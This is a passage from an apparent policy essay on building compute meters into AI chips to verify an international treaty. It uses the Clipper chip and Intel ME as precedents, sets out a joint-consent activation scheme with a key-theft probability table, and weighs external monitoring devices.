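The Chinese government has already treated the idea of tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors. When senators moved to add the three chip bills to the NDAA a year later, Beijing objected on different grounds, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

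Lost sales in China are a limited reason to avoid extra provisions. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, and another bill in the package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips in China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. Buyers elsewhere matter more, because a company in Malaysia or the Gulf states can also ask what else an American chip might report.

Chinese suspicion is a central problem for a treaty. China would have to rely on meters in American chips to confirm that American companies were keeping to a limit, and it might have to accept such meters in the American chips in its own data centres. A hidden provision would be useless for a treaty, because its discovery would confirm China's suspicions.

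### The Clipper chip

The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it so that callers could keep their conversations private from everyone except investigators with legal authority. It worked as follows:

1. The factory gave each chip a secret key and split the key into two halves.
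2. Two federal agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, each kept one half.
3. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that contained the call's encryption key, locked with the chip's own key.
4. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves, unlock the block and listen to the call.

The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not check it freely. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the US government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the block of data. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In under an hour, a computer could find a false block that passed the test by trying one after another. The encryption would then work normally, but investigators could not unlock the call. Few people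 bought Clipper telephones, and the project had ended by 1996.

Opponents who equate a compute meter with Clipper are overstating the risk. Anyone who held both halves of a Clipper key could listen to private conversations, but a meter's device key signs totals and can't decrypt a customer's data.

But the precedent offers lessons for design. A secret method invites distrust, and a field that is too short can't be lengthened once the chip is made. Splitting the key also did little to reassure foreigners, because the same government held both halves, and a safeguard that depends on several keyholders works only if their interests differ.

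### Dormant features

A dormant feature is hardware that the factory builds in and leaves switched off. Failing to document such a feature can cause distrust, as happened with Intel's ME, a small management processor in Intel's computer chips. In 2017 researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turned most of the ME off. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for a US government security programme. The setting reduced what the chip could do without its owner's knowledge, but because Intel had kept it secret, people still asked what else the company hadn't documented.

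Open documentation of a dormant meter would mean publishing the circuit's design, what it counts, who can activate it and what it can send. The chip's signed attestation reports would show whether the meter was active. Location replies must be signed but don't need to be secret, so the designer could leave them readable, and an operator could inspect every field before forwarding a reply.

Documentation tells the owner what the meter can do but doesn't stop a government from activating it alone. Joint consent would address that problem:

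1. The factory stores fingerprints of several parties' public keys in the chip's fuses.
2. An activation order names the chips, the reporting interval and an end date.
3. Each required party signs the order.
4. The root of trust checks the signatures, activates the meter and records the change in the usage log.

The number of required signatures affects security and usefulness. Suppose three parties each hold a key, and each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen over five years.

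| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can activate the meter | Parties that can block activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | None |
| Two of three | 0.12% | None |
| All three | 0.0008% | Any of them |

Requiring every keyholder to sign is the safest protection against stolen keys, but it lets any one of them block activation. An operator that holds a key could refuse to have its compute counted just when the verifier becomes suspicious. It would be better for a treaty to require signatures from both rival governments and leave each to compel its own companies by law. Either government could still refuse to activate the meters, but that would in effect be refusing the treaty, and the other side would know from the start.

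Joint consent has a technical weakness as well. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, so a government that could pressure Nvidia might obtain a version that skipped the signature check. The designer could put the check in read-only code or fixed circuits instead, but then nobody could repair a mistake in it. Some read-only code is worth that risk here if it is short and engineers from both sides have examined it.

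Owners may also worry that activation would expose their past use. To keep that use private, the chip can store the meter's reading at activation and report only the increase since then, which is all a verifier needs for a limit that begins on that date.

### The argument for equipment outside the chip

Some of these disputes would not arise if the verifier counted computation with equipment that the chipmaker didn't supply. Baker and colleagues set out six approaches to verification that are largely independent, so a failure in one need not defeat the others. Only one relies on security features built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

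This plan suits rival states well. China could build its own sensor and, once American engineers had examined it, install it in an American data centre without having to trust Nvidia. The devices could also cover chips already in use. The bill's exclusion of chips in the United States would not matter, since the authority would come from a treaty.

The main objection is that someone has to enter each data centre to attach the devices and return when they fail, and a government may refuse access. On-site audits, the bill's weakest option for chip signatures, are useful here because they accustom operators to outsiders examining their hardware. But the audits take place abroad, and a treaty would need the same access to American sites.

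Baker and colleagues warn that developers have also yet to build or thoroughly test many of the monitoring devices, so a government that left meters out of its chips would be relying on another unproven technology. External measurements give only estimates, so an operator without meters has to disclose more of its work. Avoiding that disclosure may eventually do more to persuade operators to accept meters than any argument about enforcement.

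Meters and external sensors can also be used to check each other. Baker and colleagues therefore make a good case against relying on the chip alone, but a weaker one against spending a few dollars on a meter that might later reduce the number of sensors and inspections needed.
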